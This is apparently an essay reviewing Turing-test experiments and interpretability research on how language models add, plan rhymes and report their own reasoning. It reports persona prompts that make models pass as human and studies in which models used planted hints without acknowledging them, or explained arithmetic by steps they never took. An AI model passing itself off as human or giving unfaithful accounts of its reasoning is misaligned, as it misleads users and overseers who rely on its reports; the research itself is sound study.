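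The model also matters. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and the closest comparison in the table is with GPT-4o, which the students identified 83 per cent of the time in five minutes. The gap between 83 and 97 per cent is much smaller than the headlines of the two studies suggest. More time could explain part of it, and so could chance, since there were only 37 games.

Accuracy also depends on who the judges are. The San Diego students were more accurate than the online workers against every machine. They asked more logic and maths questions, and could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch. Judges in New Zealand also shared a university with many of the human witnesses. But the San Diego students still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over their own classmates in 69 per cent of games, so shared background can't be the whole explanation.

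The Finnish result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could pass for a person under long questioning. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but participants were also answering another judge's questions during that time, and on average they asked only about five of their own. The software also instructed the model to match the length of the person's answers, which removed a possible clue. With 33 definite verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could have been anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

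Bergen had said that models "have the ability to appear human-like" but may be less able to work out what that requires. If people had to work it out for them, some of the credit for a pass would belong to the people who wrote the prompt. GPT-5.2 worked it out for itself, which weakens this objection to persona prompts. Jones and Bergen also argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This is a good defence of their claim that the models passed, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the character's manner of speaking.

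### Pretending to be a friend

Judges have more to go on when they know whom a machine is imitating. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build a system that imitated the lead author, Muhammad Rizky Wellyanto. For each reply, the system searched a decade of his message history for relevant passages. It also had a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends then played the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two players and decides which one is a particular person.

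In ten rounds, the machine competed against one of Wellyanto's friends, who was also pretending to be him. Judges picked the machine in seven. In another twenty rounds, it competed against Wellyanto himself, and judges picked him in 13. Either result could easily be due to chance, so the experiment can't establish that the machine is more convincing than his friends or less convincing than Wellyanto himself.

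The judges didn't know that any player was a machine. When the researchers asked afterwards, before revealing the truth, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. The rules kept players to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and barred questions like what the judge had given the player for a birthday. People find the game hard even without a machine. In a separate study with groups of three people who knew each other well, judges identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds.

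The machine's style raised suspicion mainly when it was overdone. Friends noticed too many emojis and the same "Yo bruh" opening three times. One said that Wellyanto does write "let's gooooo", but usually at the end of a conversation. Another had expected him to push back after an insult, but the machine let it pass. A stranger judging a made-up 19-year-old has no memories of how that person writes, only a general idea of how young people do.

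### Seeming more human than a person

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games, so they chose it more often than the real person it was competing against. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs talk. A machine can sound more like a judge's idea of a person, or less like their idea of an AI, than a particular person does. A judge may therefore choose a machine that types "lol" over a shy student who writes in careful sentences.

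If a machine talked exactly like a randomly chosen participant, it would win about half of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent, so it differed systematically from the people it played against. Anyone who knew this result could identify the person 73 per cent of the time by picking whichever witness the judge had rejected. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so some of them would regularly beat others. This is a fair answer to the charge that GPT-4.5 failed by doing too well, but it means that GPT-4.5 resembled an unusually convincing participant.

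Jones and Bergen also considered whether the models succeeded through superficial tricks, such as slang that judges wouldn't expect from an AI. They accept that style mattered, but argue that models "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone". A machine in their test has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, which takes more than seeming plausible.

Slang alone wouldn't be enough, because a machine that made no sense would lose however casually it wrote. But once both witnesses make sense, a trick can decide the result. Suppose that judges go only by typing errors, that the machine always makes one, and that 40 out of 100 people do. The machine beats the 60 people who type cleanly. The judges have to guess between it and the other 40, which gives it about 20 more wins. It wins about 80 per cent of the time, although its only advantage is that it makes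 typing errors more often. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Judges can also rely on outdated ideas about people and machines. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as their reason for choosing a witness in 23 assessments of single exchanges. They took it as a sign of a human every time, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In earlier Finnish research, where people pretended to belong to a group they weren't part of, language had been the best clue for catching them, but trusting it made judges do worse against GPT-5.2.

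A machine can fool people and still leave traces in the text. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 judges pairs of written answers to questions about short stories involving irony or deception. One answer in each pair was by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. The judges did better than chance against both models but noticeably worse against GPT-5. They had relied heavily on length to spot GPT-4, whose answers were much longer than people's, but GPT-5's answers were not. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation, repetition and typos could still separate people from GPT-5 with about 93 per cent accuracy, and GPT-5 was a much better judge than the humans. The study used single answers, not live conversations, and a persona prompt that asked for typos would remove one of the clues.

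## Whether further questions can reveal a different mechanism

Most judges in these experiments made small talk, so we can't infer from their mistakes what better questions would have uncovered. The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argued that good enough questions would expose any machine that had not lived a human life. He agreed with Turing that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but objected that the test is too sensitive to mechanism, because an intelligent machine whose ideas came from a different kind of life would always fail.

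### Flugly and the dry leaves

French's questions, which he called "subcognitive", draw on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. One asks how plausible "Flugly" would be, from 0 to 10, as the surname of a glamorous film star. Another asks the witness to rate dry leaves as hiding places. No reference book contains the answers. "Flugly" reminds people of "ugly", which rules it out for a film star, but also of "cuddly", so it would suit a teddy bear. Definitions of dry leaves don't mention that children hide in piles of them, yet people think of this as soon as someone asks. French suggested a rating of about 4.

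The judge prepares by putting 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people from the witnesses' culture. During the test she asks both witnesses the same questions, and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average ratings. She needs a long list because people disagree about any single rating. Suppose that each question points to the right witness 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A judge who follows the majority of 5 questions will be right about 68 per cent of the time. With 51 questions she will be right about 93 per cent of the time, and with 101 about 98 per cent. Judges in Jones and Bergen's short games had no time for such a list, so they could easily have missed a real difference in associations.

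French explained his complaint with a parable about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail this test. Similarly, French imagined a person whose eyes are attached to their knees. Crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would mean something different to this person, and a judge could detect the difference by typing questions, although eye position has nothing to do with intelligence.

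French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, added questions about the body. In one, the witness presses both palms together, folds down the two middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and tries to separate each of the other pairs of fingertips. The ring fingers can't be separated. Someone with hands can try it, whereas a machine would need to know a great deal about the muscles of the hand. He also asked whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like a slap on the backside, cold water on the head, cold soup in the mouth or a foot waking up after being asleep. Everyone he asked chose the foot waking up.

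If French is right, a pass under this kind of questioning would show a great deal about a machine's inner workings. It would mean that the machine had associations much like ours, which it could have acquired only by living much as we do.

### Second-hand experience

The last step is doubtful, because people who have smelled fresh bread also write about it, and a machine might get the right answer from what they wrote. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried this with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate radios as musical instruments, his program counted the pages on which "radios" appeared within ten words of "musical instruments" and divided by the number of pages that mentioned radios. It then rescaled the results to run from 1 to 10.

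| Object | Pages with "musical instruments" close by | Pages with the object | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana peels | 1 | 2,998 | 1 |
| Radios | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells | 5 | 1,880 | 10 |

Turney's program also put the uses of "Flugly" in the order French expected, rating the name 1 for the actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 10 for the teddy bear. This was partly luck. "Flugly" was too rare to search for, so the program looked for any capitalised word beginning with "Flu". The only match for the actress was a page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. Turney's only check that the ratings seemed human was an informal survey.

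French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, then tried the program on their own questions. It rated lawyers as slimeballs at 1.06, slightly below lawyers as kangaroos at 1.17, while 26 American undergraduates thought slimeballs was one of the best matches on the list. It also chose John as the best name for both a father and a mother. The two words tend to appear on the same pages, and the program had no information about how a father and a mother differ.

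They also pointed out that a clever judge could try her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it got wrong. To pass, a machine would have to answer every such question like a person, not just most. This is still good advice for judges, since anyone can now test questions on a public chatbot. The particular failures matter less today. A language model would not call a mother John, because it learns far more from text than which words occur near each other.

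French later moved towards Turney's position. In *Dusting off the Turing test* (2012), he imagined a machine with recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard, said and read. He asked whether it was "so far-fetched" that such a machine could build a network of associations similar enough to ours to pass. He also wrote that somebody had almost certainly posted the result of the finger trick online, or would do so after reading his article. A published question therefore soon stops being useful, and the judge has to keep inventing new ones.

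### Smell, movement and mood

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this experience models pick up from text. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales covered general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others covered how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, such as smelling a flower, or by moving a particular part of the body. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with each other.

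| Kind of scale | All four models: scales with no sign of a shortfall | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The overall pattern is what French would have predicted, since the models did worst where bodies matter most. But only GPT-4 had any successes on the senses or movement, and it lacks a body just as GPT-3.5 does. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and the study found that visual training was associated with closer agreement with human ratings on scales related to vision. Gemini had also learned from images, though, and it fell short on all six senses. A machine evidently doesn't need to live like a person to rate sensations as people do, although learning from text left gaps in these models' ratings.

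Newer models have nearly closed the gap with people when asked for ratings, but not when they associate freely. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and mere word associations. They then measured how closely each model's mixture of answers followed the human mixture from word to word, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. No model scored above 0.38, whereas two groups of people compared with each other would score about 0.97.

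Models gave too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and rewording the instructions didn't close the gap. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Yet when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate nouns on 14 scales, the best came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. French's rating questions may therefore be among the easier for a current model, and a judge might do better to ask what "justice" brings to mind.

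She would still need patience, because the figure of 0.97 compares group averages, and any one person's four answers for "justice" would be far less typical. A witness who answers "scales, court, law, blindfold" could well be a law student rather than a machine.

### Programs as judges

Judges can also question a witness closely without preparing a list. By September 2025, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues had run a live test for *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* in which each judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. They made some mistakes when the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards were disabled, but they identified it more often in longer conversations.

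These results suggest that active questioning helps identify the machine, but many of the clues had little to do with how it arrived at its answers. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI. It also handled advanced scientific jargon with suspicious ease, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. Developers can remove most of these clues without fundamentally changing the model.

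The main part of the study comprised 72,191 simpler tests, in which 1,916 human judges and 10 automated ones were given a finished answer or conversation and judged whether it came from a person or a machine. The tests covered six tasks: captioning images, associating words, conversing, naming an image's main colour, naming the objects in it, and predicting where people would look. For most of the automated judges, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers and trained a simple classifier on these lists to separate human answers from machine ones. The table gives the percentages of human and machine answers that each kind of judge identified correctly.

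| Task | Human judges: human / machine answers | Trained classifiers: human / machine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67 / 46 | 72 / 83 |
| Conversation | 66 / 47 | 65 / 67 |
| Naming objects | 53 / 63 | 90 / 72 |
| Eye movements | 63 / 50 | 79 / 80 |

The classifiers also did much better than people at word association, but worse at colours. In the conversation task, the classifiers saw only single sentences, while people read the whole exchange. People judged the chatbot Blenderbot's conversations with other machines to be human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they did real conversations between people, but the classifier detected Blenderbot more easily than any other machine.

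So the answers carried traces that people missed. No single feature, such as sentence length or punctuation, reliably identified the machines across the tasks, and a trace may not be visible in any one answer. In the colour task, for example, a classifier could do better than chance from the colour names alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had picked up people's habit of occasionally giving rare answers. A thousand answers without any unusual colours might therefore be suspicious. Many of the machines in the study are old, but Zhao and colleagues were able to separate GPT-5's answers from people's, which suggests that newer models leave traces too.

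The classifiers' advantage came partly from training on more examples. When the researchers trained them on only the few labelled examples that some human judges received, people did better than the classifiers on captions, about as well on conversation, and worse on word association. The classifiers were also less accurate on a machine whose answers they had not been trained on.

Without such practice, a chatbot can be a poor judge of other chatbots. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported in October on an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT also judged conversations poorly when it had no examples to learn from. With one labelled example, it recognised 59 per cent of the human speakers and 56 per cent of the machines. It beat people on the three visual tasks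 without any examples, so untrained chatbots are not bad at every task of this kind. But a chatbot can evidently produce human-sounding conversation without being good at recognising a machine's.

Recognising a machine also doesn't show that it works differently from a person. A classifier could learn to separate Jane Austen's sentences from Charles Dickens's, but that wouldn't show that the two novelists had different kinds of brain. The traces prove that the machine's responses differ from a person's for at least some inputs. To learn how the machine produces its responses, we need a difference that one method would produce and another would not.

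### Mistakes that people don't make

Mistakes can be differences of this kind, as the slips in multiplication were. In a conversation with a judge, a machine can deliberately answer slowly or get a sum wrong, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. Failure at something people find easy is therefore much stronger evidence of a different mechanism than failure at something people find hard.

In an early example, *Embers of Autoregression* by McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers better when the answer was a likely sentence. Anyone who decodes a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places should do almost as well with an odd sentence as with an ordinary one. This suggests GPT-4 was partly guessing what a message would probably say. People guess too, for instance when they read bad handwriting, so the size of the effect matters more than its existence. GPT-4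 is also an old model, and a model that writes out each shift before answering has less need to guess.

The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes how Gene Tangtartharakul, Katherine Storrs and their colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini visual tests like those a neurologist might give a stroke patient. The models easily recognised a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette, but they did badly at comparing the lengths of lines, matching unfamiliar blobs and separating overlapping shapes. On more than a dozen of the simple and intermediate tests, they scored low enough to count as having a clinical deficit.

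Storrs says that people with selective visual problems usually have trouble with complex things such as faces. People who struggle with simple shapes usually struggle to recognise objects too. The models' pattern of strengths and weaknesses suggests that they can recognise a banana without the judgements about lines and shapes that usually accompany this ability in people. This evidence is only suggestive, because doctors have reported a few patients with a similar pattern. Storrs attributes the models' weakness to training data that contain plenty of named objects but few captions saying exactly where the lines are. If so, better captions might fix the weakness and so remove this clue to a different mechanism.

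### From pen-pals to molecules

French's judge may only type, so she could not use these pictures. Harnad thought typing too narrow a channel for a different reason. A real pen-pal might receive a blue object in the post and have to comment on its colour, which a computer with no senses could not do. He therefore ranked the robotic test, T3, above the typed test, T2. The lowest level, t1, is for "toy" models that reproduce only a fragment of what people can do. T4, above T3, requires internal function to match, and T5, the highest, requires the candidate to be physically the same as a person in every detectable respect.

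Each step up the hierarchy leaves fewer possible mechanisms, since a machine that can write letters may still be unable to cross a busy street. Harnad also required that a machine passing T2 be able to correspond like a real pen-pal for a lifetime if necessary, so a five-minute game would not count.

French denied that a harder test was needed, because he thought typed questions could already reveal that a machine did not have a body like ours. Harnad partly agreed, since he suspected that only something with a robot's abilities could pass T2. The language models' success in short games doesn't refute either view, because the judges didn't ask French's questions or continue the conversation for a lifetime. Models' current ability to rate smells they have never smelled is a bigger problem for both views.

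Harnad defends stopping at T3 with a thought experiment. In it, you learn that nine close friends of 40 years are all man-made. Three are unlike us inside, three have synthetic working parts that surgeons could swap with ours, and three are made of real biological molecules. Harnad argues that you could not safely deprive any of them of their civil rights, and he concludes that behaviour is the final test of whether something has a mind. Knowledge of the brain may help engineers build a T3 robot, but it can't override the test's result.

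This is persuasive about how to treat the nine friends. But the example also shows that passing T3 does not reveal the mechanism, because all nine pass, including three that work differently from us inside. A robot's movements rule out more mechanisms than a pen-pal's letters do, but they are still behaviour. Only T4 reveals the mechanism, because it requires looking inside.

Even T4 doesn't quite test process equivalence. A silicon machine that used long multiplication to work out 13 times 24 would take the same kind of steps as a schoolchild, but it would fail T4 because its parts don't work like neurons. Harnad's hierarchy goes straight from matching behaviour to matching the brain's fine workings, with no level for a machine that follows the same procedure in a different material.

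### Clues that training can remove

A judge with a prepared list of questions, plenty of time and some statistics can detect several differences between today's models and people. The models' free associations contain too little emotion, their answers vary in unusual ways, and some of them fail at visual tasks that people find easy. The visual failures are the most informative about the models' inner workings, because they show that an ability can exist without others that normally support it in people.

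But anyone who can measure such a difference can also train a model to remove it. If a developer obtains the judge's list of average ratings and trains a model until its answers fit, the judge can no longer use those ratings to tell the model from a person, though the model may still arrive at its answers differently. Finding a difference is therefore much stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ than finding none is that they are the same. And if two systems would give the same answers to every question, with the same delays and mistakes, no behavioural test could separate them, whatever their mechanisms. Block's lookup machine is the extreme case, for the hour of conversation it covers.

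Hiding every difference would be hard, and it would put some constraints on the mechanism. French proposed that the judge ask each witness to place their nose on an X on the screen, then flash letters at various points. Some letters would fall on the blind spot, where the optic nerve joins the human eye, and a person would not see them. A machine without human eyes would have to calculate which letters a person would miss and leave them out. French thought this would be a very strange thing to build, but the judge would still receive the same list of letters from the machine as from a person.

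## What has been found inside language models

A judge who suspects that a witness is a machine can only ask more questions, but a researcher with access to a language model's stored numbers can record everything that happens between a question and its answer, then run the question again and change any part of the process. The hard part is interpreting the records, which are huge quantities of numbers.

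*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a series of layers to produce the next token. The layers contain artificial neurons, but a single neuron usually has several unrelated roles, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network that replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", patterns that stay inactive on most text and often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then traced which features made which others more active on the way to an answer.

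The second network only approximates the original, so the tracing gives the researchers a hypothesis. To test it, they suppress or strengthen some features in the original model and see whether the output changes as they predicted. For example, the model correctly says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Using the tracing, the researchers found features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state on the way to the capital, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

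Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In one example, tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths to add 36 and 59. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

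The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of that procedure.

The answer sounds human because every correct method gives 95. The explanation sounds human because the model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote. It learned to add differently, through training that adjusted its stored numbers until they produced the right sums, whether or not anyone had ever described the resulting method. A judge who asked both questions would get two convincing replies and draw the wrong conclusion about how the model adds.

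Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. It also estimates the total, as people sometimes do, but it works out the last digit in parallel, whereas someone using the method taught at school would carry the 1.

The model also uses the feature for 6 + 9 in text that isn't about arithmetic, such as when it predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

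### Angles and rules of thumb

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three other models add numbers below 100. They found that the models place numbers around circles, as one of the small networks trained on clock arithmetic did, but use several circles and a line. On a circle of ten, each step is 36°, and 36 and 6 share a position because they have the same last digit. The other circles have 2, 5 and 100 steps. To add two numbers, the models produce the positions that belong to the sum, which is equivalent to adding the angles:

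| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 steps | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 steps | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 steps | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The line, which represents size, can rule out 195. The smaller circles are still useful alongside the circle of 100, because its steps are only 3.6° apart and a small error would give the wrong number. The same error would hardly matter on the circle of ten.

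To check that the models use these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on pairs of sums that differed in the first number. While the model worked on one sum, they replaced its activity for the first number with the activity that their circles and line predicted for the other sum's first number. This raised the score of the other sum's answer about 86 per cent as much as inserting the real activity did. They suspect that the model combines the two sets of positions using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they couldn't isolate this step.

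Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had described much the same process as a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. One neuron they found responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range, including the correct 158. Other neurons respond when a number is even or has a particular remainder, and the correct answer gets the highest score because many neurons raise it. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It didn't fall to zero because other rules still raised the correct answer's score.

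| Study | Models | Account of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One path for rough size, another for the last digit |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Positions on circles and a line |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Many neurons, each with its own rule |

All three accounts describe models that combine several partial clues, some about size and some about remainders, and none reports the method taught in school. The accounts are also more compatible than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a rule of thumb, but it could also be reading a position on the circle of two. The accounts disagree mainly over whether the parts make up a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues think that circles are only part of the explanation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark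 accept that their procedure may be one of several that a model uses together. Both studies examined two of the same models, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

These results concern short sums in models that treat a number like 36 as a single token. Adding column by column would be less natural for them than for a child who sees a 3 and a 6. With longer numbers, models seem to keep track of carries. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier work on a model whose answers to ten-digit sums were often off by one, because noise pushed an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found similar errors in leading models from 2025. Most of their mistakes in long additions came from misaligning the numbers or misjudging borderline carries, such as carrying a 1 when the digits added up to only 9. Together, these two errors accounted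 for 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A machine with a noisy, graded carry signal has a reason to miss a carry more often when the digits add up to 10 than when they add up to 17, while a schoolchild who forgets to carry has no obvious reason to do so.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Other findings are more familiar. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They also influenced the words in between, such as "like". Although the model produces one token at a time, it was working towards a rhyme rather than waiting until the end of the line to look for one.

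When the researchers suppressed the planned word and inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that ended in "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. People who write verse often choose a rhyme first too. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their features missed some plans or because the model doesn't always plan.

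Smaller models seem to plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent the upcoming word "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters (stored numbers) usually chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the incorrect "a" more common. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often selected a rhyme early, but they seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

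In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the rhyming plan in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Inserting a word at the line break usually made it the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", because the models were far smaller than Claude and the available features were much cruder. A reader can't tell from a finished couplet whether its author planned the rhyme, and these studies suggest that some models plan rhymes and others don't.

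### Thoughts that the model can report

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to find concepts that a model represents internally but hasn't written down. For each word in the model's vocabulary, researchers find the pattern of activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They asked Claude to think of a sport, and the pattern for "soccer" was active before it answered. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

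This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had selected the patterns for their tendency to make the model say particular words. In a more convincing test, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the pattern for "spider" became active before it answered "8". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". The "spider" pattern was therefore part of the reasoning, not just preparation to say the word. Replacing "France" with "China" also changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

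These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still spoke fluently but lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. A Turing test judge who made only small talk might not notice the loss.

Anthropic compares the patterns to the thoughts that people can put into words, as opposed to processes such as keeping their balance. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claims a similarity in function, not in construction. It also notes that the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it captures only part of the model's unspoken reasoning.

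### When a model explains itself

Claude's report about rugby followed from its internal state, but its explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer in a separate computation, which may not use the information that produced the answer. ChatGPT may have produced its explanation of Vera's pronouns this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in their questions. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Reading more transcripts wouldn't reveal whether an unmentioned hint played no part in producing the explanation or shaped it without appearing in it.

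Models' self-reports can still be partly accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues on models that choose between options with several attributes, as a person might weigh a flat's price against its size. The models' reports of how much each attribute mattered correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75, even for kinds of choice not covered in training. But these reports concern steady preferences, and a model could describe those well and still be wrong about the steps behind a particular answer.

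*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if the report is correct, would change if the state changed, and isn't just inferred from what the model has already written. Being correct is not enough because a model might say truthfully that it is a neural network only because its developers trained it to say so. The study found evidence that models can meet these conditions when researchers disturb their internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models can report on their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently.

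Healthy people misreport their reasons, as do patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position could have affected them. Like Claude, they gave a plausible explanation that left out what had influenced their choice.

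*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people and models are in the same position, since a person explaining a remark doesn't report what their neurons did either. This is true, but Claude described arithmetical steps that it hadn't taken, whereas someone who has just added two numbers on paper can usually say whether they carried a 1. The shoppers who chose stockings are a better comparison, because they had no access to the cause of their choice. A false explanation is therefore no evidence that a machine works differently from a person. The evidence that Claude does comes from the tracing.

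### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so the finished picture shows its output for every input it can receive. Matching pictures therefore show that the two networks behave identically across the whole task, which no Turing test could establish.

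The first network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures, let them choose the ones they liked, and produced variations of those. The skull emerged through this process without anyone setting out to make it. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network to copy the skull by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's stored numbers, until the two pictures looked identical.

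The bred network is orderly inside. It represents the skull's left–right symmetry in its early layers and uses the same information for both sides. Changing one of its stored numbers may open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing a number distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it stores what should be one piece of knowledge in several places, and "entangled", because changing one part disturbs others. They think the bred network is orderly because its ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

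Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may be fractured and entangled too, which could make it harder for them to learn or create new things. Their evidence is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten, as if it had separate ways of adding stationery and poultry. GPT-4 gets both right. They accept that GPT-4 may have learned one general method, although it might instead have more separate methods that cover more cases.

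The result may not extend to language models. Each skull network is tiny and learned a single picture, while a language model has a different design and learns from a vast range of text, which may push it towards methods that work everywhere. Neither skull network is a model of a brain either, and Kumar and colleagues call their own comparison of the bred network to a human brain imperfect.

Some findings from inside language models also count against the strongest version of the hypothesis. Claude uses its feature for 6 + 9 in both sums and journal references, and a single change from "France" to "China" altered four kinds of answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for hours, days and months. For instance, to find the month six months after August, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert this to February. Yet Kumar and colleagues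 cite Claude's method for 36 + 59 as a sign of fracture, because it relies on rough rules instead of one general procedure. Both descriptions can be true, since a model may use several mechanisms for one sum and reuse each in many other places.

A difference in mechanism might matter even to someone who cares only about behaviour. The two skull networks, for example, stop behaving alike as soon as anyone modifies them.

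### What the methods miss

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of this research, warns that a mechanism researchers have found may be only one of several that produce the same behaviour. Most current methods explain only how a model produced a single token. A five-minute conversation contains hundreds of tokens, and researchers are a long way from explaining why a witness seemed shy or changed the subject.

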